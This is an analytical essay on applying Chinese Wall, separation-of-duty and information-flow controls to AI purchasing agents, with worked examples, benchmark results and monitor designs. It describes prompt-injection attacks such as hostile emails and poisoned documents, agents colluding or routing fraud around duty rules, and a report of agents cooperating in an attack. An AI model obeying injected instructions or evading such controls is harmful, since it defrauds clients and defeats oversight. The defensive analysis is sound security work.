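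The access history should also cover the person instructing the agent. Otherwise, an employee who works for Birch could get Alder's budget by asking a new agent for it. The monitor has to check the employee's clearance before the agent reads anything, and record whatever the employee receives as read by the employee.

Law firms have the same problem and call their version of the Chinese Wall an ethical wall. In *Agents and Ethical Walls*, Pereyra (2026), writing for Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, argues that an agent breaches the wall as soon as it opens a restricted document, even if the lawyer never sees the result. Pereyra proposes confining each agent, with its documents and conversations, to a single client matter. If the software can't confirm that a document belongs to the matter, the agent must skip it and report the uncertainty.

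For the purchasing firm, this would mean treating all clients as members of one large conflict class. A session working only for Alder could still write to Alder's files, so the firm would avoid the worst effect of the write rule. The firm also wouldn't need to know which clients compete. But the agent couldn't combine Alder's and Cedar's orders to get a bulk discount, even though a hotel chain and a hospital have no conflict of interest.

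A law firm may also have to prove in court that its wall held. Intapp, which sells software for managing such walls, warns that an AI tool may respect a wall without recording that it did, and that a later failure may also go unrecorded. Table N would provide part of the evidence if the firm keeps it and it covers the agents' reads. Pereyra and Intapp both have products to sell, and neither reports measuring how often agents cross these walls.

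### Is an agent's summary sanitised?

Sanitised data may move freely, so an agent that could sanitise its own notes could get around the policy. Brewer and Nash assumed that sanitisation was possible and left the method out of their model, but they added that sanitisation needs enough data to stop a reader from working out which company the information came from.

A summary with the client's name removed can easily fail this test. Suppose Alder and Birch are the firm's only hotel clients, and the agent publishes that hotels budget an average of $35,000 for laptops. Someone who knows that Birch's budget is $40,000 can calculate Alder's as 2 × 35,000 − 40,000 = $30,000. With n clients and an average of m, a person who knows one client's budget b can find only the total of the others, nm − b. The other clients' individual budgets become harder to infer as n grows, unless the person knows several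 of the budgets.

A summary should therefore keep the label of everything the agent read to write it until someone authorises a lower label, which is called declassification. Sandhu's 1993 paper mentions a design in which secret data may reach the public only through a special sanitising process. Such arrangements are usually exceptions to the label system, so T4 doesn't show that the sanitising process is safe.

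*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a separate language model call to check the output. The call receives only the protected records and the proposed output, and approves the output only if it is unrelated in meaning to every protected record. That seems a reasonable check on a message that shouldn't contain anything confidential. But it would reject sanitised market data, because a useful average of clients' budgets is related in meaning to those budgets.

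A model that decides on labels also becomes part of the system that everyone has to trust. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a design for controlling access to documents, treats the AI assistant as untrusted but the model that labels documents as trusted, because wrong labels can make the gate enforce the wrong policy. For the hotel budgets, the purchasing firm could replace the model with a fixed procedure that publishes an average only when it covers a minimum number of clients. The firm would have to choose the minimum and watch for repeated averages that reveal one client's budget by subtraction.

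### From datasets to capabilities

A conflict class can be any set X of things that are dangerous in combination, not just a set of companies. Let H be the set of everything a session has already accessed or used. The Chinese Wall rule is |H ∩ X| ≤ 1, which allows at most one member of the class. A looser rule might allow up to k members, or |H ∩ X| ≤ k.

A rule of this form is much shorter than a list of the combinations it forbids. With ten competing companies and a limit of one (k = 1), a single rule forbids 45 pairs. Two well-known rules for agents cover three capabilities and allow any two (k = 2), so they forbid only the full set of three.

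In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gave that name to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Together, these let an attacker steal data through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something that an AI system reads. For example, an attacker might send an email telling an agent to forward its owner's password reset messages. The theft requires the hostile email, access to the private messages and a way to send them out, so removing any one stops it.

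To apply this rule, the firm has to classify what each tool can do, much as it has to assign companies to conflict classes. Counting tools isn't enough. Willison describes a single set of GitHub tools that could read public comments written by an attacker, open private code and publish the results. Loading an image from a web address can also send data out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

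- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta requires either supervision, such as a person's approval, or a new session with an empty context. The purchasing agent has all three, so the firm would have to restrict one of them.

| Property restricted | What the agent can still do | What becomes harder |
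|---|---|---|
| A | Read client files, place orders and pay | Dealing with unfamiliar suppliers |
| B | Read any mail and write to suppliers | Buying to a client's budget, and probably paying |
| C | Read everything and draft orders | Acting without a person's approval |

Meta also lets a session change its properties if the change breaks the path of an attack. An agent might search the web with A and C, then lose its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. The session's history matters here, as it does in a Chinese Wall. If the agent has already read a client's file, taking away its access to client files doesn't remove the budget from its context, so the firm would still have to restrict A or C.

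In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's addition of state changes. But in a comment posted soon after as simonw (2025), he objected that Meta's original diagram marked the combination of untrusted input (A) and the power to change things (C) as safe. He argued that this pair can cause harm even without private data. For example, a purchasing agent that never opens a client's file could still act on a stranger's email and order 200 laptops. Willison acknowledged that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

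Combining B and C can also do harm without an attacker, for example if the agent tells a supplier how much Alder can spend. Meta says its rule isn't enough to prevent harm from agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

Another gap appears when two sessions share files. The agent that copied the forged bank details into the shared notes has A and B, and the agent that made the payment has B and C, so each seems to obey the Rule of Two. To apply the rule correctly, the monitor has to treat the notes as untrustworthy input, so it needs labels that persist across sessions.

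Both rules can make agents much less useful. McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, that the agents businesses already use often have all three of Willison's capabilities. Meta concedes that its rule fits poorly with background work, where asking a person for approval is disruptive, and that people may approve a warning without reading it.

The argument for accepting this drawback is that attempts to detect prompt injection have often failed. Willison summarises an October 2025 study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and 500 people in a competition defeated all of them. This is good evidence against relying on those defences alone, but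 the study didn't test the Rule of Two. Meta's examples are hypothetical, and its article reports no trial of how many attacks the rule stops or how many tasks it prevents.

### What the firm must still list

A Chinese Wall needs an up-to-date record of who competes with whom. *Control 2.4*, a guide to setting up such barriers for Microsoft's Copilot assistant in financial firms, requires a compliance team to document the policy before anyone configures the software. The first step after that is to define segments such as investment banking and research. The software can't determine from the files alone which separations the law or a contract requires.

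Even a complete list may not fit into classes. Suppose Alder runs hotels and conference centres, Birch runs only hotels, and a new client, Dale, runs only conference centres. Alder competes with both, but Birch and Dale don't compete with each other. Brewer and Nash put each company in exactly one class. If all three share a class, an agent that has read Birch's file can't read Dale's, even though the two don't compete. If Dale has a separate class, an agent can read both Alder's file and Dale's, even though they do. Capozucca and colleagues credit T. Y. Lin with solving this, in the same year the original model was published, by recording conflicts between pairs of companies instead of using classes. The read rule then blocks a file if its company conflicts with any company whose files the principal has already read.

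Conflicts also change. *Caching and Auditing in the RPPM Model* (2014), which includes a Chinese Wall in a broader access control system, assumes that membership of the conflict classes stays fixed. But Cedar might buy a hotel chain after the agent has read both Cedar's and Alder's files. Updating the classes would stop new combinations, but the agent's context and notes would still contain information from both clients. The firm would have to find the affected sessions and either delete that information or keep those sessions away from work that involves both clients.

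A Chinese Wall policy separates the data of competing clients, so it doesn't prevent harm within a single client's affairs. An agent can place the seventh laptop order for a client, delete that client's last delivery note and pay a false invoice while using only that client's dataset. The read rule lets the agent open every file it needs, and the write rule lets it change them.

Conflicts of interest can also arise between an agent's developer and its users, not just between two clients. Stanford HAI warns that developers may steer agents to serve their own interests over those of users, and that no rule currently requires them to disclose such conflicts. If the purchasing agent's developer earned a commission from one laptop maker, the agent might favour that maker even if it read only Alder's files. The firm couldn't add this conflict to its list unless it knew about the commission.

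## Does separation of duty still work when the parties are AI agents?

Unlike a Chinese Wall, separation of duty can stop the purchasing agent from paying a false invoice within one client's files, because it requires different principals to carry out different steps. A monitor can enforce that requirement on agents as strictly as on people, whatever order they work in. It is less clear how much protection a second agent adds. Two employees rarely make the same mistake, and an employee who wants to commit fraud takes a risk by looking for an accomplice, but two agents that run on the same language model may make the same mistake without communicating.

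### Fixed duties and flexible ones

Static separation of duty assigns conflicting steps to different people permanently. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) gives the example of a department where data entry clerks record invoices, purchasing officers check them against the goods received, and supervisors authorise payment. Real offices are more flexible. A purchasing officer with time to spare may help enter a backlog of invoices, provided somebody else verifies them.

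Dynamic separation of duty permits this because its rules depend on what each principal has already done. In Nash and Poland's version, a user may carry out a step on an invoice only if they have permission for that kind of step and have carried out no other step on the same invoice.

Static separation may suit AI agents better than human staff. An agent that can only pay invoices costs almost nothing while it waits for work, so a firm could run one agent per duty. But a change of permissions can defeat static separation. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, 2007) describes an employee, Bob, who orders goods, then loses the permission to order and gains the permission to authorise payments. Bob can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. An agent that receives new permissions for every task could be able to do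 the same several times a day.

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri also state the static requirement formally. A task needs the permissions p₁, …, pₙ, and the policy demands at least k users, where 1 < k ≤ n. Write perms(u) for the permissions of user u. The system is safe if, for every choice of k − 1 users:

perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}

A system is safe under a separation-of-duty policy that requires k users if no group of fewer than k users holds every permission the task needs. Suppose a purchase needs four permissions (to order, record the invoice, confirm receipt and pay) and the policy requires three users. If Alice can confirm receipt and pay, and Bob can order and record the invoice, the two of them hold all four permissions, so the system is unsafe.

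Checking this condition is coNP-complete in general but fast when k is small. With 100 agents and k = 3, a program has to examine only 4,950 pairs. The check is of little use if an agent can create more "users" by starting sub-agents, so an agent and its sub-agents should count as one principal, as they do for a Chinese Wall.

Li and Wang (2008), in *Beyond Separation of Duty*, let a policy specify who the parties must be as well as how many. They write "two different clerks" as Clerk ⊗ Clerk, where ⊗ means that different users must satisfy the two parts. A firm could write Person ⊗ Agent to rule out a purchase that only agents have handled.

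### The fictitious vendor

The fraud Clark and Wilson described consists of an order to a nonexistent company, a record of a delivery that never happened, and a payment. Suppose agents A, B and C work for a firm, and A sets out to commit this fraud, perhaps because of instructions hidden in an email. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) distinguishes four kinds of dynamic separation, and the results for A depend on which kind the firm uses.

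| Kind | What the rule forbids | What happens to A | What the monitor must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Acting in two conflicting roles at the same time | A switches roles between steps and completes the fraud | Which roles are active now |
| Object-based | A second action on the same item | The monitor refuses the delivery record | Who has acted on this purchase |
| Operational | Having permission for every step of the task | A lacks the permission for at least one step | Which permissions A's roles include |
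| History-based | Performing every step on the same item | The monitor refuses the payment | Who performed which step on this purchase |

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri object that the simple rule doesn't separate duties, because a user can close one session and open a new one in the other role. An agent could do this in seconds.

A can also get around the history-based rule without an accomplice. It places the order, records the delivery and leaves the payment to B. The order and delivery record match the invoice, so B pays in good faith. The operational rule has the same gap if A lacks only the permission to pay. Object-based separation closes the gap, but it requires a different principal for every step, which may be stricter than necessary. For example, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri consider letting the person who places an order also record the invoice.

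A more precise rule specifies which steps conflict. To prevent this fraud, whoever places an order may not record its delivery, and whoever has done either may not pay for it. To enforce the rule, the monitor needs a history H, where H(u, a, t) is true if principal u has performed action a on target t. Simon and Zurko describe this as a generalisation of the Chinese Wall's table, which doesn't distinguish between kinds of action. When u asks to pay for purchase t, the monitor refuses if H(u, order, t) or H(u, record delivery, t) is true. Like the Chinese Wall, this rule works regardless of how the agents plan their tasks.

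The firm must also treat the order, the delivery record and the payment as a single target, the purchase file. If each were a separate target, the monitor would let A act on the payment because A had never acted on it before.

Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, proposed attaching the rule to the file itself. Each item carries an expression that lists its permitted steps and gradually turns into a record of who performed them. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, gives the example of a voucher for a cheque, which starts out like this:

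prepare • clerk; approve • supervisor; issue • clerk

After Tom prepares the voucher and Dick approves it, the expression becomes:

prepare • Tom; approve • Dick; issue • clerk

Tom is a clerk, but he can't issue this cheque because each step requires a different person. Harry, another clerk, can issue it.

A voucher goes through only a few steps, so it can carry its whole history. An account may have hundreds of entries over many years, so Sandhu would keep only a short record of who opened and closed it. That record is needed because the person who opened an account should not approve cheques for it. The vendor register needs a similar record. Otherwise, A could register the fictitious company in March, let B and C handle an order and its delivery record in June, and then approve the payment.

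Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr point out that standard role-based access control, which gives users permissions through their roles, can't express object-based separation of duty unless designers add a history of what users have done.

Some practical exceptions to separation of duty are also riskier with agents. For example, when few staff are present, Nash and Poland would let a second employee repeat a step and replace the first employee's name on the record, so that the first employee can perform a later step. This is reasonable if the second employee accepts responsibility for the work. But if agent B replaces agent A's name on an order without checking it, A can then pay for the order, and the record will name two principals when only one made a decision.

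Sandhu also considered programs that make the decisions themselves. Some people had argued that one program could then prepare, approve and issue a cheque, provided its programmer did not use it in production, a condition close to Clark and Wilson's rule for certifiers. Sandhu wanted to keep three programs and forbid any one programmer to modify all of them. For agents, this suggests separating control of the prompts, because an employee who writes the instructions for A, B and C could commit the fraud through all three. Sandhu's rule is harder to apply to the language model itself, because one company may supply it for all three agents.

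### When both reviewers make the same mistake

Simon and Zurko recall that Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random which employees handle a transaction, so that accomplices could not count on working together. Random selection does little when the parties are copies of the same agent, since each copy will probably react to a forged delivery note in the same way. Agents built on different models can still share a prompt that tells them to trust a certain supplier, or read the same poisoned document. They may also cooperate deliberately, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

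Suppose two agents review every invoice and each misses 5% of frauds. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of frauds. If the second agent misses 60% of the frauds that the first one missed, both miss 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%. Out of 10,000 frauds, 300 would get through instead of 25. The second reviewer is still worth having, because a single reviewer would let 500 through, but it provides much less protection than it would if the mistakes were independent.

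The 60% is only an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured the rate for agents that review purchases. Studies of other tasks do find that language models often fail together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was φ = 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

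k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of similarly correlated judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. If two fraud reviewers had the same correlation and each missed 5% of frauds, about 2.1% of frauds would get past both (0.05² + 0.391 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.021). The correlation could be different for invoices.

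Using models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to only 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not eliminate the errors they shared.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The 60% in the invoice example is a different measure, the chance that the second reviewer makes a mistake at all. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. If a firm upgrades both its reviewers, each may therefore make fewer mistakes, but when both are wrong, they may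 be more likely to make the same mistake.

Models' errors seem to overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models, one of them the older GPT-4o, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The human range comes from earlier research, so part of the gap may exist because the people and the models answered different questions.

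How the firm combines the reviewers' answers also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Separation of duty usually gives each reviewer a veto, so one reviewer who correctly rejects an invoice can stop the payment even if the majority would approve it. However, any reviewer can also block an honest invoice by mistake.

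Giving the reviewers different evidence probably helps more, much as Louck's memory system requires two independent sources. One reviewer could check the warehouse's scanner records while the other confirms the bank account with the bank.

### More agents or more checks?

A firm may believe that its system requires two parties for an action that one can carry out alone. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) looks for these cases by listing outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, and finding every minimal sufficient coalition for each. A minimal sufficient coalition is a group of principals that can bring about the outcome together, but not if any member is missing.

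In a bank where a case handler can pay clients directly, the minimal sufficient coalition for a payment is {handler}. If a reviewer must approve the payment, it becomes {handler, reviewer}. If nobody has access to payments, there is no such coalition.

Chen and colleagues derive three measures from these coalitions:

- **System Authority** is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can bring about at all.
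- **Authority Separation** is the average size of the smallest coalition, taken over the outcomes that the system can bring about.
- **Principal Authority** shows how much one principal can do. The principal scores 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it can't contribute. The measure is the average over all listed outcomes.

They applied the measures to 599 outcomes and 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode. The table covers 11 of the configurations. Each Gemini row combines two configurations, one with a language model that reviews actions and one without.

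| Configuration | Outcomes within reach | Average number of principals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, with approval by the user | 597 | 1.47 |
| Codex, with approval by a model | 597 | 1.47 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 1.00 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 1.86 without model review, 2.84 with it |
| Gemini, Auto-edit | 552 | 1.69 without model review, 2.67 with it |
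| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 1.01 without model review, 1.99 with it |

In Codex with user approval, the main agent can achieve 318 outcomes alone and another 279 together with the user. Full access adds only two outcomes, but it lets the agent achieve all 599 alone. This raises the agent's Principal Authority from (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764 to 1.

OpenCode's Plan configuration forbids the main agent to use the built-in file editor, but Plan and Build can produce the same 537 outcomes. This is because the agent in Plan still has a shell, which can also change files, and can delegate work to other agents that have one. Gemini's planning mode removes the shell, which reduces the reachable outcomes from 552 to 76, with or without model review.

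Adding an agent can have two opposite effects, which Chen and colleagues call replication and separation. In replication, the new agent can do alone what the first agent could already do alone. For example, OpenCode's Explore agent is meant for looking through code, but it has the same Principal Authority as the main agent, 0.896. In separation, the new agent must take part. Model review in Gemini's Yolo mode lowers the main agent's Principal Authority from 0.916 to 0.468 and gives the reviewer 0.450.

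If the purchasing firm adds agents B and C with the same permissions as A, any of the three can commit the fictitious vendor fraud alone. They check one another only if a rule requires different agents to carry out the steps.

The measures describe what a system makes possible, not how often it happens or how much harm it does. If the researchers missed a route, the number of principals needed could be lower than the table lists. Each reviewer also counts as a full principal, even if it is careless or similar to the main agent. Gemini's 2.84 therefore overstates the protection if the agent and its reviewer tend to make the same mistakes.

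### Influence between agents

A reviewer can be a separate principal and still depend on the agent it reviews. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) uses a graph to show how agents can influence each other. An arrow can run from agent U to agent V if U can write to something that V reads, or if the two can communicate directly. Direct communication counts as influence in both directions, because even a one-way request usually gets an answer.

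To keep only the important arrows, Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree and defines a distance between two actions a and b on different resources:

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0. F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the data. For agents that share a resource, the influence of U on V is the greatest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. For agents that communicate directly, it is the greatest distance between any of their actions. The graph includes an arrow only if this influence is at least θ, a threshold the company chooses.

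The collusion predicate then looks for pairs of agents in the graph that meet any of these conditions:

- U can approve access for V, and U can also influence V.
- U can approve access for V, and V can influence U.
- U can influence V, and the actions within their reach cover two areas that the company wants to keep apart.

Influence may pass through other agents. The word "collusion" is a little misleading, because the predicate depends on permissions and doesn't require intent or communication about a fraud. The condition in which V influences its own approver is the most relevant to the purchasing firm. If A writes the delivery record that B uses to approve A's payment, B may be relying only on A's account of events.

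But whether the predicate catches this depends on θ. Parisel works through an imaginary company with F = 1.75 for the most distant pairs:

| Smallest unit that contains both resources | Distance |
|---|---|
| The same team in Finance | 0.014 |
| Finance | 0.055 |
| Operations, which contains Finance and Engineering | 0.219 |
| The whole company | 0.875 |

The example sets the threshold θ at 0.21875 to catch influence between Finance and Engineering. Two agents that work only in Finance can't reach it, because even an F of 2 gives a distance of only 0.0625. The predicate would therefore miss a fictitious-vendor fraud carried out entirely within Finance.

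Lowering θ would bring those agents into the graph but also produce many more warnings. An approver has to read the request, so the requester always has some influence over the approver. With a very low θ, almost every approval arrangement would count as collusion.

A separate limit, τ_aut, is the greatest distance allowed between any two actions that one agent can perform itself or reach through agents it influences. The company chooses both limits based on its tolerance for risk and on how it has drawn the tree and assigned sensitivities. The distance doesn't distinguish reading from deleting. The model also leaves out time and the order of actions, so although it can help a designer find risky arrangements before agents start work, it can't replace a history of who did what. Parisel illustrates the theory with the imaginary company and reports no test on real agents.

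### A person as the second party

The obvious way to avoid pairing two similar agents is to make one party human. A manager probably makes different mistakes from a language model and is less likely to obey an instruction hidden in an invoice. The manager can also call the warehouse to ask whether the laptops arrived, and can lose their job for approving a fraud.

Nash and Poland describe the RGL250, a hand-held device that banks and other firms used in the 1980s and 1990s to authenticate payment instructions. A clerk typed in the details, and the device produced an authentication code only after two officers from separate teams had approved them. Managers chose the officers each day to make collusion harder. The clerk did not have to log in, because the officers were responsible for checking the clerk's work. The same arrangement could work with an AI agent in the clerk's place, and no one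 would have to trust the agent.

This protection depends on the officers actually checking. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report that people accept most permission requests from coding agents. This is consistent with approval fatigue, where people stop reading because there are too many requests, but it doesn't prove it, because most requests may deserve approval. A better test would be to plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and measure whether people miss more of the harmful ones as the total number of requests rises.

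If the purchasing agent handles 50 purchases a day and a manager has to approve four steps in each, the manager gets 200 requests, or one about every two and a half minutes in an eight-hour day. Gemini users face a similar choice between Default mode, which requires them to confirm 473 of the 552 reachable outcomes, and Yolo mode, which requires confirmation for only seven. Default is safer if users read what they confirm, but the larger number of requests gives them more reason to stop reading.

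The firm could instead involve the manager in only a few decisions, such as the first payment to a new vendor or any change of bank details. The manager should see the original documents and evidence from outside the purchase file, because a manager who reads only the agent's summary is likely to repeat any mistake the agent made.

Approval rules also have to be practical in daily work. Nash and Poland warned that if rules halt work whenever an authorised person is at lunch, staff will break them, for example by borrowing passwords. If a manager gave the agent his or her own password to save time, the agent could act as both parties, and the history would show a proper approval by a second principal.

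### What the firm must still list

The firm has to decide which pairs of steps conflict, and it can easily miss one. Suppose there are four steps: adding a vendor, ordering, recording the delivery and paying. The firm forbids any one agent to perform both steps in five of the six possible pairs, but it sees no harm in letting the agent that added a vendor also record a delivery.

Agent A can exploit the one pair of duties still allowed. It registers a fictitious vendor with very low prices and waits for B to order from it in good faith. A then records a false delivery, and C pays because the records match. Forbidding that pair too stops this fraud, but every purchase from a new vendor then needs four different principals.

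The firm must also find every route to the same outcome. Li and Wang note that a workflow may have branches and loops, and that someone must verify that none of them bypasses the policy. An agent that can't pay a fictitious vendor might still be able to change a real vendor's bank details just before C pays a genuine invoice, or issue a refund for goods that nobody returned. The firm has to start from the outcome it wants to prevent, money reaching an account that nobody independent has checked, and work back to every tool that could cause it.

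## Can a monitor judge a sequence of actions that nobody foresaw?

A monitor can recognise many kinds of harmful sequence as they happen, even ones that nobody foresaw, because it can apply a general rule to the trace so far and the next call. This leaves the firm less to work out in advance. But some harms can't be recognised from a single trace, and to prevent those a monitor has to block some harmless work too.

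### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce if it watches a program run and can only stop it. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result, these are all safety properties, which roughly means that they meet two conditions:

- The sequence of actions is enough to tell whether a run complies.
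- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.

"Orders for this client never exceed $30,000" is a safety property, but "the agent eventually pays every approved invoice" is not. However long the agent has delayed a payment, it might still pay tomorrow, so there is never a right moment to stop the run, and stopping it would leave the invoice unpaid. A monitor that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties, but it then has to do part of the agent's job.

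Schneider described such monitors as automata. The monitor keeps a state q and has a rule δ that gives the next state for each permitted action. If δ gives no next state, the monitor stops the run. For the laptop budget, q is the amount ordered so far:

δ(q, order for x dollars) = q + x, provided that q + x ≤ 30,000

After six batches of laptops, q is 28,800, so the monitor refuses the seventh, whatever the agent did between orders.

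*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies Schneider's approach to an agent's tool calls. Each contract pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee that the agent must keep, and the monitor reports on each separately. A monitor may only need to refuse one call, rather than end the run. In an example from *Agents as Software* (2026), a shop's agent tries to issue a refund before anyone has checked that the customer returned the goods. The monitor blocks the refund, and the agent makes the check first. This monitor keeps only a compact summary of the run, such as the facts established so far and the total spent.

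### Why one trace can't show a leak

Suppose the agent reads that a client has $30,000 to buy laptops at $1,200 each, and asks a supplier for a quote on 25. Whether the request reveals the budget depends on what the agent would have written for a different budget.

| | Message if the budget is $30,000 | Message if the budget is $48,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Please quote for 25 laptops | Please quote for 25 laptops |
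| Agent 2 | Please quote for 25 laptops | Please quote for 40 laptops |

Agent 1 asks for 25 laptops because the client has 25 new employees, so the supplier learns nothing about the budget. Agent 2 always spends its whole budget. If it has $30,000 and laptops are $1,200 each, it also asks for 25, and a supplier that knows its policy can calculate the budget from the order. The two agents then produce identical traces, so no test of that trace can identify which one leaks the budget.

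Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, introduced a term for policies of this kind. A trace property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of trace properties, so it applies to everything a system might do and not just to one run. Information-flow policies are the most prominent case, as Finkbeiner explains in *Temporal Hyperproperties*, because they compare two or more traces, for example the outputs that result from different values of a secret. Let T be the set of all traces a system can produce, in(t) the public inputs in trace t, and out(t) what an outsider sees. In its simplest form, the requirement is that for all t and t′ in T:

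if in(t) = in(t′), then out(t) = out(t′)

This is called non-interference. Agent 1 satisfies it and Agent 2 doesn't.

A monitor sees only the current trace. The usual solution is to enforce a stricter rule that the monitor can check on a single trace, such as "after reading a confidential file, the agent may not write to outsiders". This rule is a safety property. It stops Agent 2's leak, but it also stops Agent 1's harmless message.

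### Folding the history into a label

Label systems keep a short summary of the run instead of searching the whole trace. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how such a system labels data, passes the labels on to whatever the agent derives from that data, and checks them before each call. If a session has label s and the agent receives data with label ℓ, the session's new label is s ⊔ ℓ. This is the "join" of the two labels, the mildest label at least as restrictive as both. For example, Trusted ⊔ Untrusted is Untrusted, and Public ⊔ Confidential is Confidential.

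A label can also list the people who may read something, and joining two such labels keeps only the people on both lists. In Microsoft's example, Alex's agent reads one email that Alex and Priya may see and another that Alex and Marco may see. The agent's reply gets the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own. This prevents Priya's sales figures from reaching Marco by accident.

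For the purchasing agent, suppose outside mail is Untrusted and client files are Confidential. The monitor allows orders only from a Trusted session and outgoing mail only from a Public one.

| The agent's call | Session label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a supplier for its price list | Trusted, Public | Allow |
| Read the supplier's reply | Untrusted, Public | Allow |
| Read the client's budget | Untrusted, Confidential | Allow |
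| Ask the supplier what $30,000 will buy | Untrusted, Confidential | Refuse, because the session is Confidential |
| Order four laptops | Untrusted, Confidential | Refuse, because the session is Untrusted |

The monitor catches the leak without a rule about budgets or suppliers, and it would do so for any order of calls in which the agent reads the file first. But its last refusal blocks an ordinary purchase, much as Biba's low-water mark did.

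### Keeping text away from the planner

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system designed to avoid this problem. When a tool returns text that would raise the session's label, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the language model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text. If a user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the decision to send them depends only on the user's request, even if one of the emails contains hostile instructions.

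Some text has to be read before the agent can continue. FIDES can give it to a second language model that has no tools, and store the answer in another variable. It can also restrict the answer to a fixed form that can't hold an instruction from a supplier, such as yes or no, and show that answer to the main model. For example, the purchasing agent could ask whether a quoted price is at most $1,200 and order only if the answer is yes.

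Costa and colleagues include the form of an answer in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source while rejecting free text. This limits how much information gets through, but not the harm it can do. A single false yes to "Is this invoice genuine?" may be enough for a thief. The labels also don't record how many answers were combined. Ten yes-or-no answers can select among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans, but joining their labels gives the same label as a single yes or no.

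FIDES enforces explicit secrecy, which covers information that passes directly from one place to another. This condition is weaker than non-interference, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something from its choices. Costa and colleagues considered non-interference too restrictive, because it would essentially ban any publicly visible change after the agent had read a secret.

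They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attack goals hidden in the data that agents read. An ordinary agent running on the older model GPT-4o fell for 152 attacks. FIDES with its policy checks switched off fell for 21. With the checks on, neither did. The difference then was in how much work they could complete when nobody was attacking:

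| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Team chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text let the agent complete some of the tasks that the policies had blocked, except in travel, where the policies rarely blocked the ordinary agent and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. Many banking tasks failed, as intended, because they required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. One task, which was to change a password if the agent found a suspicious transaction, succeeded because the agent judged the transaction by its amount alone and didn't look at the hidden description.

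The zero depends on the researchers' labels, which marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A firm wouldn't have that information about its own mail and files. The tests also left out the restricted answers, which Costa and colleagues found unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks, so the results provide little evidence about how safe those answers are.

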